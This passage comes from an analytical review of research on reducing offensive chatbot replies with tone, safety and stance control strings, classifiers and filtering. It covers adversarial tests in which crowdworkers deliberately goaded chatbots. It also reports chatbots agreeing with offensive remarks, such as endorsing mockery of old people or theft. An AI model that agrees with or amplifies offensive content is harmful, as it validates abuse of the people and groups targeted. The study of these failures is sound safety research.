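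A more likely reason is that a reply has to suit the message as well as the string. A cheerful answer to a hateful remark about someone in the photo might still discuss the subject, repeat some of the wording or partly agree. People who wrote positive replies to negative messages may have done the same, in which case the model learned it from them. The flag rate for those human replies would show whether they did, but the paper gives a human rate only for opening remarks.

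Having to fit a message might also help explain why most rates are lower on the second turn than on the first. Under "negative", the rate falls from 67.20% to about 31%. In the Image-Chat paper, Shuster and colleagues had a model pick the human reply from 100 candidates. Giving it the tone label raised its accuracy from 37.6% to 54.0% on the first turn, and from 39.4% to 51.9% on the second, when it also had the previous message. So the label helped somewhat less when there was a message to answer, but the difference seems too small to explain a fall of more than half.

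The test probably understates how much a hostile user can weaken the string's effect. The negative messages were remarks about a photo, not attacks on the chatbot, and their tones include "anxious" and "childish". A negative message also gives the model more opportunities to agree with something offensive in harmless words, and a classifier that reads only the reply would miss that agreement.

### Why the blocklist found almost nothing

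Shuster and colleagues also checked every reply against a blocklist. On the first turn, no remark under "positive/neutral" or "negative" contained a listed word, with or without gendered-word control. Of the 5,000 remarks under "cruel" in the exact-label model, three contained a listed word, while the classifier flagged 4,938. The highest blocklist rate in the experiment was 1.42%, for second-turn replies under "cruel".

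The paper's claim that positive tones reduce offence "by a large margin" on both measures is hard to defend for the blocklist. In the exact-label model, first-turn replies had no blocklist hits for "cheerful" and "relaxed", one for "angry" and three for "cruel". There is no difference between the broad strings.

The model seldom swears in these conversations because the crowdworkers who wrote its training data seldom did. For the later turns, Shuster and colleagues told the crowdworkers not to write discriminatory, racist or sexist comments, or offensive comments about religion or politics, and warned that they would reject submissions containing any. People who had to be cruel within these limits would tend to write insults without swear words, and the model learned from those.

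An experiment by Xu and colleagues confirms that the classifier mostly flags replies without listed words. They prevented BlenderBot from producing any word on a blocklist and had it answer 2,000 Reddit conversations. This necessarily reduced the blocklist rate to zero, but the classifier's flag rate fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model can still be offensive using only permitted words.

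Part of the gap could come from the classifier flagging too much. It ranks the tones as a reader would expect, with "cheerful" lowest and "cruel" highest, so it must be detecting something relevant. But it might be responding to general unpleasantness, such as an angry remark about the weather in a photo, which is negative but offends nobody. The near-total flagging of "cruel" remarks is believable, but it is harder to believe that 67.20% of replies are offensive in a category that includes shyness and wishfulness.

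### Whether gendered-word control reduces offence

Shuster and colleagues report that gendered-word control lowered offence across all tones. In their tables, the flag rate is lower with the control in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is the "negative" string on the first turn, where the rate rises from 67.20% to 71.96%, or about 240 more flagged remarks on 5,000 photos. Blocklist hits also rise in some cases, such as from 0.06% to 0.38% on the first turn under "cruel".

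The exception makes the general claim less convincing, but it doesn't affect an operator who uses "positive/neutral", because the rate for that string falls by 32% to 42% in every comparison. Averaged over all the labels, the combined model's first-turn rate is 38.1%, compared with 39.8% without gendered-word control. For opening remarks, adding the control seems to have widened the gap between the two settings more than it lowered offence overall. Each version also comes from its own training run, and two runs can differ by a few points by chance.

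A string about gendered words like "he" and "wife" can affect offence if offensive replies contain such words more often than harmless ones do. The string would then make offensive replies less likely, along with all other replies that mention men or women. The classifier may also have learned to associate gendered words with insults, in which case some of the improvement would be fewer false alarms. Under "relaxed", the first-turn rate drops from 16.86% to 7.30%, a surprisingly large fall for a tone that should produce few insults.

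Xu and colleagues tested gendered-word control without a tone string on the text-only BlenderBot. Their string specifies whether a reply contains male words, female words, both or neither. Setting it to neither reduced the flag rate from 10.0% to 5.3% on Reddit conversations and from 1.8% to 0.7% on ConvAI2. Unlike the photo experiment, this comparison includes a model without the string, so it is better evidence of a reduction.

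The size of the effect is puzzling, however. Before the control was added, at most 13.1% of BlenderBot's replies on Reddit contained a gendered word. If the string only removed those replies, the classifier must have been flagging about 40% of them for the flag rate to fall to 5.3%. Setting the string to female words, which put a female word in about 40% of replies, should then have pushed the flag rate towards 20%. The rate was actually 9.8%, slightly below the original model's.

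One possible explanation is that the string for female words mostly adds harmless mentions of wives and sisters. Another is that the extra training made the model less offensive whatever the string, and that forcing it to mention men or women cancelled the gain. Running the retrained model with no string would help distinguish these explanations.

In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation*, Lau (2021) ran that test on a smaller BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. On 2,000 ConvAI2 conversations, the classifier flagged 0.40% of the original model's replies, 0.40% of the retrained model's replies without a string, and 0.45% with the string set to no gendered words. The string did reduce gendered words, cutting male words from 7.90% to 1.40% of replies and female words from 5.25% to 2.10%.

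So Lau found no reduction in offence on the dataset where Xu and colleagues had found one. The contradiction is weak, because 0.40% of 2,000 is only eight replies, which leaves little room for improvement. But when Lau set the string to both male and female words, the flag rate rose to 1.85%, which suggests a real link between gendered words and flags, at least for this model.

Human judges assessed gendered-word control for offence only in the adversarial test by Xu and colleagues, which used 180 conversations where crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The judges found 55.6% of the replies acceptable with the control and 55.0% without it, a difference of one reply. The control had halved the flag rate on ordinary Reddit conversations, but it gave no visible protection against deliberate provocation. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be the wrong test for a method aimed at gender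 bias, and they still recommend the control because raters found the chatbot equally engaging with and without it.

### Effects on the quality of the replies

Shuster and colleagues conclude that their safety measures did not make the chatbot less engaging. They ran several quality checks, but none covered the tone string in a full conversation.

Shuster and colleagues first measured perplexity, averaged over Image-Chat and the four text datasets. It was 9.70 for the exact-label model, 9.74 after adding either broad strings or gendered-word control, and 9.95 with both. They attribute these small increases to the broad strings being less specific than exact labels.

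That explanation doesn't fit the test, because they gave every model the exact labels when measuring perplexity on Image-Chat, for consistency. The broad-string model still handles exact labels well after seeing them on only a quarter of the images, but the figures don't measure how well it predicts human replies under "positive/neutral". The explanation also doesn't account for the combined model's largest perplexity increase, from 8.88 to 9.41, which was on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset without tone labels.

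Raters also compared the models' opening remarks about photos and chose which model talked about the image better. They preferred the broad-string model to the exact-label model 51% of the time. The combined model won 44% of its comparisons with the exact-label model and 59% of those with the broad-string model. None of these differences is statistically significant. Raters preferred the broad-string model 80% of the time over a copy that had never received photos, so remarks under "positive/neutral" depend on the photo's content.

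The claim about engagement rests on text-only chats, with more than 100 ratings for each pair of models. Raters were evenly split between the exact-label model and the version with gendered-word control. They preferred the original BlenderBot to the gendered-word version 57% to 43%. That difference is not significant, but with about 100 ratings, a preference has to reach roughly 60% to be significant. The comparison did not include the broad-string models, and the models it tested had no tone string during the chats.

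Shuster and colleagues therefore never tested their original reason for using broad strings, that replies in one marked tone seem contrived. Nobody rated whether "positive/neutral" made the chatbot sound more natural than "playful" or "cheerful". The published examples leave some doubt that it did, because in three conversations with the combined model, about a teddy bear and two supposed buildings, the chatbot's opening remark begins with "I would love to".

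## Calm, hostile and "safe" strings in Facebook AI's safety comparison

The photo experiments compared tone strings only with each other. In October 2020, Xu and colleagues compared them with a chatbot that had no string, as part of a study of several methods for reducing offensive replies. On ordinary Reddit conversations, the string "calm" cut the flag rate from 16.1% to 3.8%. On conversations in which people had deliberately provoked a chatbot, human judges accepted 60.0% of the replies with "calm" and 62.2% of the replies with no string.

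### Labels for tone and labels for safety

Smith and colleagues had added tone labels to BlenderBot only during fine-tuning, on fairly polite conversations between crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues instead trained new models from scratch on Reddit comments, with a string attached to each example. The comments included a great deal of abuse, so the models had a better chance to learn which strings go with it. Training from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so the models had only 400 million parameters, about a seventh as many as BlenderBot.

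The tone strings came from a classifier trained on Image-Chat, which predicted the tone of each reply. Xu and colleagues also trained a model on a Safe/Unsafe string, which shows whether a safety classifier classified the reply as offensive. When using a model, the operator sets the tone string to a tone such as "calm", or the Safe/Unsafe string to "Safe".

In principle, the "Safe" string should prevent offensive replies better than any tone string, because a good safety classifier would mark even a cheerful insult "Unsafe". The model would then produce offensive replies only if the classifier made a mistake or the model failed to follow the string.

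### Flag rates on Reddit conversations

Xu and colleagues had the models reply to Reddit conversations kept out of training, and checked the replies with a blocklist and a safety classifier. The last column of the table compares each classifier rate with the rate without a string.

| String at use | Tone category | Blocklist | Classifier | Change in classifier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Positive | 2.0% | 3.8% | 76% lower |
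| Casual | Neutral | 1.7% | 4.3% | 73% lower |
| Cheerful | Positive | 1.6% | 4.9% | 70% lower |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.6% | 6.0% | 63% lower |
| Safe | None | 0.9% | 6.1% | 62% lower |
| Formal | Neutral | 2.2% | 6.7% | 58% lower |
| Relaxed | Positive | 9.3% | 13.0% | 19% lower |
| No string | None | 4.2% | 16.1% | |
| Angry | Negative | 55.8% | 65.7% | 4.1 times as high |
| Unsafe | None | 22.8% | 74.4% | 4.6 times as high |
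| Hostile | Negative | 39.1% | 81.4% | 5.1 times as high |
| Cruel | Negative | 37.2% | 85.9% | 5.3 times as high |

Five of the six positive and neutral tones cut the flag rate by more than half. The paper's standard automatic test uses 2,000 Reddit conversations. If this one did too, chance would move the 16.1% rate by only about 1.6 points in either direction, too little to explain the drops.

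The blocklist results show the same pattern, except for "relaxed". The blocklist found almost nothing in the photo experiments, but Reddit, unlike Image-Chat, has plenty of swearing for a model to learn. Because the blocklist and the safety classifier work so differently, their agreement makes it less likely that the improvement is an artifact of the classifier.

The "no string" model could be the tone model with its string left off or a separate model, because the paper describes it once as the default style and once as a baseline without control. Which one it is makes little difference, because an ordinary 400-million-parameter model that Xu and colleagues trained on the same Reddit data had a flag rate of 15.9%.

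Xu and colleagues tested only single tones, not the broad "positive/neutral" string from the photo experiments. That string covers 117 labels, and the table has rates for only six of them, ranging from 3.8% to 13.0%. A model set to "positive/neutral" would probably do better than one with no string, but no one has measured by how much.

### Why "Safe" did no better than "calm"

The "safe" string scored worse on safety than "calm", "casual" and "cheerful", although it is the only string that refers to offence. It did so despite an advantage in the scoring, since one safety classifier supplied its training labels and another judged the results.

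The two settings of the string suggest how well the model learned it. If a model without a string behaves like a mixture of the "Safe" and "Unsafe" settings, the share w of "Unsafe" replies in the mixture should satisfy

16.1 = w × 74.4 + (1 − w) × 6.1

which gives w = 14.6%. This is close to the 16.5% of human replies on Reddit that the classifier flags. So the string seems to split the model's usual behaviour into two parts, as conditional training should. But the split is incomplete. A model that followed the string perfectly would have a flag rate near 0% under "Safe" and near 100% under "Unsafe", provided that the labelling classifier agreed with the scoring one.

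"Calm" may do better than "Safe" because it describes a much smaller group of replies, most of them probably far from insulting. About five-sixths of Reddit replies would get the label "Safe", including many that only just pass, so a model set to "Safe" still imitates most of what people write on Reddit. If the model follows either string imperfectly, it is probably less likely to offend when set to "Calm".

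Another possible explanation is that "calm" makes the chatbot bland. In the one published example, a person asks the "calm" model how it feels about less competent people, and it replies that it has no real opinion and just enjoys watching the game. A chatbot that often answers this way will rarely offend, but few people would want to talk to it. Xu and colleagues had people rate how engaging many of their chatbots were, but not the tone models.

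### Why "relaxed" does so little

"Relaxed" is a positive label, but it lowers the classifier's flag rate by only 19% and more than doubles the share of replies with a listed word, from 4.2% to 9.3%. Xu and colleagues do not explain why.

If the classifier flags every reply that contains a listed word, then 9.3 of the 13.0 points under "relaxed" come from replies with such words, and the other 3.7 come from offensive replies without them. The same subtraction gives 3.3 points for "cheerful" and 11.9 for no string. On this assumption, "relaxed" seems to suppress insults made of ordinary words about as well as "cheerful" does, but it adds a lot of swearing.

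The swearing could come from the labels. The tone classifier learned the "relaxed" label from remarks about photographs by people who hardly ever swore. Reddit text is very different, and the classifier may have labeled easy-going profanity there as "relaxed". If so, the dialogue model would have learned to swear when set to "relaxed", and some of the flagged replies would be coarse without insulting anyone.

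This explanation can't be complete. "Casual" seems just as likely to attract swearing, but only 1.7% of its replies contain a listed word. "Relaxed" also had a high flag rate in the photo experiments, where its opening remarks contained no listed words. A pleasant-sounding label may not produce inoffensive replies, so each string needs its own test before an operator uses it.

### Adding the Safe string to a finished chatbot

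A developer who already has a chatbot would prefer to add a string by fine-tuning it instead of training a new model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot to use the Safe string. The share of replies flagged on Reddit conversations fell from 10.0% to 8.0%, a reduction of 20%, compared with 62% for the small model trained from scratch. On the politer ConvAI2 conversations, it fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. For 2,000 conversations of each kind, that is 40 fewer flagged replies on Reddit and 26 fewer on ConvAI2.

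The choice of fine-tuning data may explain the weak result on Reddit. The classifier flags only 3.9% of human replies in ConvAI2, one of the sets normally used to fine-tune BlenderBot, against 16.5% on Reddit. If Xu and colleagues used the normal sets, the model had few "Unsafe" examples to learn the string from, and those were probably mild. It had already learned Reddit's insults during pre-training, without any control string. Gendered-word control, also added by fine-tuning, halved the flag rate on Reddit, so a string can have a large effect without training from scratch. The model may have learned that string more easily because gendered words are common in crowdworkers' conversations.

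The two Safe models differ in size and training data as well as in when the string was introduced, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of timing. Xu and colleagues did not consider the improvement large, and they did not include any Safe model in the test with human judges.

### Conversations designed to provoke a chatbot

The flag rates so far describe replies to what people wrote on Reddit. Xu and colleagues also studied how chatbots respond to people who are trying to make them say something offensive. They asked crowdworkers to goad various chatbots into unacceptable replies in 14-turn conversations. The crowdworkers marked every offensive reply and estimated how many people would object to it, and three other people checked the labels. This produced 5,784 conversations.

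Many crowdworkers began by swearing at the chatbot, so Xu and colleagues changed the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics instead. The chatbots then gave more offensive replies, although the crowdworkers' own messages became less offensive. The crowdworkers also got offensive replies more often as a conversation went on, presumably because they had found that chatbot's weak points.

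For the adversarial test, Xu and colleagues set aside 180 of these conversations, 30 from each of six 2.7-billion-parameter chatbots. Each model under test generates the next reply in a recorded conversation. Three people judge each reply and, according to the instructions published with their code, assess only that reply.

| 400-million-parameter model | Acceptable | Offensive to under 10% of people | Offensive to under half | Offensive to over half |
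|---|---|---|---|---|
| No string | 62.2% | 12.8% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Calm | 60.0% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 16.1% |
| Hostile | 21.1% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 40.6% |

The judges accepted 108 of the 180 replies with "calm" and 112 of the 180 with no string. The difference is well within sampling error. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference is about 10 points, or 18 replies, so the true effect of "calm" could be anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 8. "Calm" also did not make the offensive replies milder. The judges thought most people would object to 29 of the replies with "calm", against 23 with no string.

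The test was large enough to rule out an effect like the one on Reddit, where "calm" cut flagged replies by 76%. If it had cut unacceptable replies by the same share here, the judges would have accepted about 91% of its replies instead of 60%.

"Hostile" lowered the share of acceptable replies by 41 points, so the string was still affecting the model's replies in these conversations. A hostile reply is usually offensive whatever came before it, but a calm reply can still have offensive content. The paper has several examples of the untreated BlenderBot offending in a pleasant tone. When a person says they make fun of old people for being gross, it agrees and then talks about playing with its dogs. When another says they go to the park to steal things, it says this sounds like a lot of fun. A string for calm or cheerful replies would do nothing to prevent either answer.

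None of the six chatbots in the recorded conversations used a tone string, so the test's provocations were not aimed at weaknesses specific to models that do. "Calm" was also the only pleasant tone tested, so the result may not hold for a tone such as "formal", which might make a chatbot less eager to agree.

Crowdworkers talked directly to the tone models during data collection. They got offensive replies 34.0% of the time from the "calm" model, 89.5% from the "hostile" one and 29.4% from the untreated BlenderBot. Xu and colleagues advise against using these figures to rank the models, because the crowdworkers' skill changed over time and there were only 206 replies from the "calm" model. Still, the figures don't suggest that the "calm" string had a benefit the main test missed.

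### Filtering the data and blocking words

Filtering is the fairest comparison for the tone strings on ordinary conversations because Xu and colleagues tested it on models of the same size, trained from scratch on the same Reddit data. Removing individual offensive examples left 70% of the data and lowered the flag rate from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all examples from certain authors left only 30% of the data but lowered the rate only to 11.1%. Xu and colleagues conclude that many usually polite people sometimes write offensive posts, which the author filter keeps.

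The better filter and the "Safe" string have nearly the same rate, at 5.8% and 6.1%. This is plausible, since both rely on a safety classifier's labels for the training replies. The "Calm" string did better than either filter, at 3.8%. These rates come from separate parts of the paper, and each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

The study doesn't show whether filtered models handle offensive messages badly, because it didn't run the adversarial test on any of them. Filtering did work on ordinary Reddit conversations, and the model still predicted human replies in ConvAI2 as well as before.

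Blocking listed words was much less effective. It lowered BlenderBot's flag rate on Reddit by only about one or two points, and Xu and colleagues dropped the method.

### Changing the subject

The methods that did best under provocation replace an offensive reply with a harmless one. The replacement can be a bland apology or a change of subject. To change the subject, the chatbot asks whether the person wants to talk about something else and suggests a topic chosen at random from 1,087 harmless ones. People found a chatbot trained to use the bland apology significantly less engaging than the untreated one, so Xu and colleagues used the change of subject in most of their experiments.

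A developer can train this behaviour into the chatbot. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the training data, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The model then learns to write such replies itself, so it no longer needs the classifier. Like conditional training, the method keeps offensive messages in the training data, but it gives the model a specific answer to them.

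The other option is a separate classifier that runs alongside the chatbot. It checks the person's message and the chatbot's planned reply, and if it flags either one, the program changes the subject. Xu and colleagues tried classifiers trained on different data. The strongest was trained on the adversarial conversations, except those in the test, and considered earlier messages as well as the current one. Another classifier looked for sensitive topics, such as politics, religion and medical advice.

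All the models in the next table have 2.7 billion parameters. The middle column shows how often the chatbot changed the subject when people talked to it normally. For the last column, people read pairs of conversations and said which chatbot they would prefer to talk to.

| Method | Acceptable in adversarial test | Subject changes in normal chat | Preferred to untreated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 55.0% | | |
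| Trained to change the subject, from scratch | 68.3% | 0.0% | 45% |
| Trained to change the subject, by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Same, with a classifier trained on more data | 78.3% | 0.5% | 49% |
| External topic classifier | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| External safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| External classifier trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Same, with topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% | 51% |

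Only the topic classifier used alone made the chatbot significantly less engaging. The best external classifier raised the share of acceptable replies by 39 percentage points and almost never interrupted a normal conversation.

The tone models are smaller, so their scores aren't directly comparable with these. But size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the small model with no string scored 62.2%, higher than the untreated large model's 55.0%. Compared with untreated models of the same size, fine-tuning on changes of subject gained 21 to 23 points and the best external classifier gained 39, while "calm" lost 2. The "calm" score of 60.0% is also within the range of the chatbots that had no safety training, which scored between 52.8% and 62.2%.

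The adversarial test favours these methods in some ways. The best classifier learned from conversations collected in the same way as the test, often with the same chatbots, and might do worse against people who use other tactics. This similarity explains only part of its lead, since a classifier without that training still reached 87.2%. The test also counts any change of subject as a success if the judges find it inoffensive, even when a thoughtful answer would have been better.

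The Reddit results show most clearly how much these methods rely on avoiding the conversation. When fine-tuning gave little weight to changing the subject, the chatbot did so in 0.2% of its replies and had a flag rate of 7.5%. At a higher weight, it changed the subject in 29.3% of its replies and the flag rate fell to 3.3%. The version chosen for the adversarial test had a flag rate of 0.9% but changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies. The small "calm" model had a flag rate of 3.8% with no stock replies in its training, which is the best argument for tone strings in this study. A chatbot that mostly meets ordinary rudeness could use them to continue the conversation instead of repeatedly changing the subject.

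An external classifier takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open-source chatbot can remove the classifier. Xu and colleagues give these as reasons to prefer building safety into the model, although they got better results with an external classifier.

### A classifier inside the model

A later method from Meta, as Facebook had by then renamed itself, suggests that the small models could have done better under hostility. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, started from a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot trained on Reddit and added a classifier that shares most of the network's parameters. For every word or piece of a word that could come next, the model calculates

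p(token) = p(token | text so far) × p(safe | text so far, token)^γ ÷ Z

The first factor is the ordinary prediction and the second is the classifier's estimate that the text will still be safe with this token added. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent γ sets the classifier's weight, and at γ = 0 the classifier has no effect.

With γ = 1, this is the same form of Bayes' rule that describes conditional training, but applied to each token and to safety instead of tone. Arora and colleagues calculate the second factor explicitly and can strengthen it, whereas a model with a control string has to learn its effect indirectly from examples. Their best safety model used γ = 5, so even a moderate risk of offence made a token very unlikely.

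Human judges rated 107 of the model's 150 replies to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions as safe, compared with 54 for the same model without the classifier. The replies were often conciliatory, with apologies for hurt feelings, even though the model was not trained to use a particular tone. The model also replied almost as fast as before, unlike models steered by a second network in earlier methods.

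These comments are cruder than the conversations in the adversarial test, and Arora and colleagues did not include a tone string in the comparison. Still, the result shows that a 400-million-parameter model trained on Reddit can learn to answer hostile messages better, so the failure of "calm" was probably not due to model size alone.

### An "inconclusive" verdict

Xu and colleagues call their results on tone and safety strings "inconclusive" about how the method compares with the others, and say it deserves further study. Their caution is reasonable for ordinary conversations. "Calm" had a lower flag rate than filtering, but only in small models, and nobody checked whether people enjoyed talking to them. The study also has no 2.7-billion-parameter model with a tone string.

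The verdict seems too cautious when applied to deliberate provocation. The sampling error is consistent with a gain of about 8 points from "calm", but not with gains as large as those from external classifiers or from training the model to change the subject. A larger model might have followed the string more closely, but a calm reply that agreed with something offensive would still have followed the string correctly.

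Xu and colleagues recommend the external classifier trained on adversarial conversations, and call training on changes of subject promising. They did not combine either method with a tone string. The combination might be useful, because a string that makes offensive replies rarer in ordinary conversations would leave the classifier with fewer to catch. The conference version of the work, *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), is named after the adversarial conversations.

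### What BlenderBot 3 used

Meta's next chatbots followed the recommended methods. BlenderBot 2, released in 2021, was trained to give safe replies. The developers went back to an external classifier for BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the earlier comparison had found that a classifier made the chatbot safer without making it less engaging.

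The developers trained the classifier on the adversarial conversations and other data, and it classified each message in the context of the conversation. If either the classifier or a keyword list flagged the person's message or the chatbot's reply, the program changed the subject. Separate checks for topics such as self-harm and covid triggered prepared messages. The developers also trained the model on examples of people recovering gracefully after saying something offensive.

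The report does not mention a tone string among these measures. BlenderBot 3 does use control strings, but to select its next task, such as writing a search query, summarising what the person has said or composing the reply.

Without its external safeguards, BlenderBot 3 again performed differently in ordinary and adversarial conversations. After harmless messages, at least one of three automatic tools flagged 1.1% of its replies, compared with 2.8% for the original BlenderBot. After offensive messages from people trying to provoke a chatbot, the tools flagged 27.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies and 16.1% of the original's. A developer who tested only ordinary conversations would have missed that the newer and much larger model did worse when provoked.

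Provocation was fairly common once the public could use the chatbot. Crowdworkers who reviewed conversations with a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 rated 31% of user messages as bad, and 42% of those, or about one in eight user messages overall, as rude or inappropriate. Users marked 0.16% of the largest model's messages as rude or inappropriate, but the true share was probably higher because they gave feedback of any kind on only about 7% of its messages.

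Within days of the launch, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) acknowledged that the chatbot had given some offensive replies despite its safeguards, and called them painful to see. The company argued that public demonstrations were necessary to make such systems robust, and said it had already collected 70,000 conversations to improve the chatbot. Fortune (2022) contrasted this attitude with the reaction to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft quickly withdrew in 2016 after it denied the Holocaust and made misogynistic remarks.

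## Strings for offence and agreement in replies to offensive users

A chatbot can agree politely with an offensive remark. This may be one reason the "calm" string brought no measurable gain in Facebook AI's adversarial test. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured agreement separately from offence and found that people on Reddit agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with inoffensive ones. Chatbots trained on such conversations had a similar bias. They then trained a chatbot with one string for offence and another for agreement. When people judged its replies to 250 offensive threads, the rate of agreement with both strings was about 21%.

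### Stance is separate from tone

The stance of a reply is whether it agrees with an earlier comment, disagrees with it or stays neutral. Almost any tone can go with any stance, so a string that sets only the tone does not determine the stance. For example, a sympathetic reply may endorse a slur, and an irritable one may object to it.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) treats a chatbot's agreement with harmful content, which it calls the "yea-sayer effect", as a separate safety problem from producing such content itself.

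Stance is likely to be harder to control than tone for two reasons. First, stance is a relation between a reply and an earlier comment, and conditional training handled such relations badly in the small-talk experiments of 2019. Second, the right stance changes with the conversation. A chatbot can acceptably agree that a film was dull but not with an offensive comment, so an operator who sets one value for every conversation will sometimes choose the wrong one.

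### The ToxiChat threads

Baheti and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019. They picked half at random and the other half because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive. Some threads came from across Reddit and some from forums known for abuse. Two models then added a reply to each thread. One was DialoGPT, a chatbot with 345 million parameters trained on 147 million Reddit threads. The other was the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model.

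Five crowdworkers marked which comments in each thread were offensive to a person or group, and which stance each comment took towards every earlier one. Baheti and colleagues counted a comment as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five said so. The crowdworkers often differed about stance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for chance, was 0.22 for stance and 0.42 for offence. Still, the combined labels matched those of a careful in-house annotator on a sample of 40 threads.

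People agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments they replied to and 12.89% of the inoffensive ones. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Baheti and colleagues suggest that most Reddit users avoid offensive comments unless they share the opinion, so the replies come mostly from people who agree. Training data drawn from these threads leaves out readers who disagreed but didn't reply.

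The choice of forums could have exaggerated the human figures. But when Baheti and colleagues ran their classifiers over 5 million Reddit threads, they again found about three times as much agreement with offensive comments as with inoffensive ones, in each of the six months.

The crowdworkers judged 179 of DialoGPT's 2,000 replies offensive, and 389 of GPT-3's. Most of these were offensive in themselves, while a smaller share were offensive only because they agreed with an offensive comment. Only about six of DialoGPT's 179 contained a listed profanity. Its developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from the training data, which evidently eliminated most of the swearing but left much of the other offensive content.

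### Training the two strings

Baheti and colleagues turned the ToxiChat labels into control strings in four steps.

1. They trained one classifier for offence and one for stance on the annotated threads. Both read the earlier comments as well as the reply.
2. They ran the classifiers over the 5 million threads and kept only confident predictions, with thresholds that made each label right at least 75% of the time.
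3. They fine-tuned DialoGPT on about 250,000 labelled threads, with the label placed just before the reply. They did this three times, for offence alone, stance alone, and both together.
4. When generating replies, they fixed the offence string at "safe", the stance string at "neutral", or both.

There was a string for neutral replies but none for replies that disagreed, because the classifiers identified only about 10,000 disagreeing replies with high confidence, and Baheti and colleagues discarded them.

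The labels were also noisy. An F1 score combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right, and has a maximum of 1. The offence classifier had an F1 of 0.714 on all comments, but only 0.489 on DialoGPT's replies. The stance classifier had an F1 of 0.414 at spotting agreement with the previous comment. Discarding uncertain predictions helps make the training labels more reliable, but the same two classifiers also scored the results, with uncertain predictions included.

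Besides using control strings, Baheti and colleagues tried filtering the fine-tuning data so that DialoGPT trained only on the replies they wanted.

### Automatic results on 500 offensive threads

Each model replied to 500 threads that ended with an offensive comment. The last column gives the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs, a rough measure of variety.

| Model | Offensive | Agrees | Neutral | Variety |
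|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, no string | 29.6% | 13.8% | 79.6% | 0.858 |
| "Safe" string | 29.6% | 22.4% | 72.2% | 0.851 |
| "Neutral" string | 17.4% | 15.0% | 80.8% | 0.874 |
| Both strings | 20.6% | 11.4% | 85.4% | 0.864 |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies only | 16.0% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 0.856 |
| Fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies only | 18.2% | 9.0% | 86.4% | 0.878 |
| BlenderBot | 19.6% | 24.2% | 61.8% | 0.523 |
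| GPT-3 | 41.0% | 18.6% | 70.2% | 0.788 |
| People on Reddit (other threads) | 29.8% | 21.0% | 74.8% | 0.879 |

The "safe" string did not reduce offence. Replies agreed with 112 of the 500 offensive comments with the string and 69 without it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Profanity also rose, from 5.6% of replies to 9.4%.

The fine-tuning data may be the cause. DialoGPT was first trained on data filtered to remove offensive phrases, but the data used to train it on the strings included about 100,000 offensive replies. If the retrained model follows the string only loosely, it may offend as often as before because it has learned more offensive replies. Running it with no string, or with the string set to "offensive", would test this explanation, but the paper reports neither.

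The rise in agreement is harder to explain. The classifier that assigned the "safe" label took the whole thread as input, so in principle it should have marked a reply that endorsed an insult as offensive. Perhaps it missed mild endorsements, or perhaps the model learned that safe replies are usually friendly, and friendly people agree a lot. Without strings, BlenderBot and the model fine-tuned on safe replies also agreed with offensive comments more often than plain DialoGPT did.

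The "neutral" string seems to do better, with offensive replies falling from 29.6% to 17.4%, but probably mostly because its training data was clean. Baheti and colleagues trained it only on threads in which every comment was inoffensive. The model fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies had a similar rate of 18.2% without any string. Ecosyste.ms' *Toxic Classification Model* (2024), which reproduces the instructions for the study's code, shows that this model's examples came from the same set of inoffensive threads. The "neutral" string was meant to control agreement, but the agreement rate rose slightly, from 13.8% to 15.0%. Its training included no examples of a neutral reply to an offensive comment.

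Both strings together brought agreement down to 11.4%, or 12 fewer replies than the baseline, which is within sampling error.

### What human judges found

Baheti and colleagues then had two annotators judge four of the models' replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third annotator settled disagreements. The annotators counted a reply as plausible if it made sense in the thread.

| Model | Plausible | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Offensive |
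|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, no string | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| Both strings | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies only | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |

With both strings set, the model agreed with 54 offensive comments and gave 57 offensive replies, compared with 53 and 65 without them. The margin of error on each difference is about 7 percentage points, so the strings could have a modest effect in either direction. The judges' labels did not show the small drop in agreement measured with the classifier. The classifier seems to have missed a good deal of agreement, since it found agreement in 13.8% of plain DialoGPT's replies and the judges found it in 21.2%.

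The paper's abstract reports that its best model gave 19% fewer agreeing replies and 29% fewer offensive ones. That model was fine-tuned on safe, neutral replies rather than controlled with strings. Out of 250 replies, 10 fewer agreed with the user and 19 fewer were offensive, so the drop in agreement could easily be due to chance.

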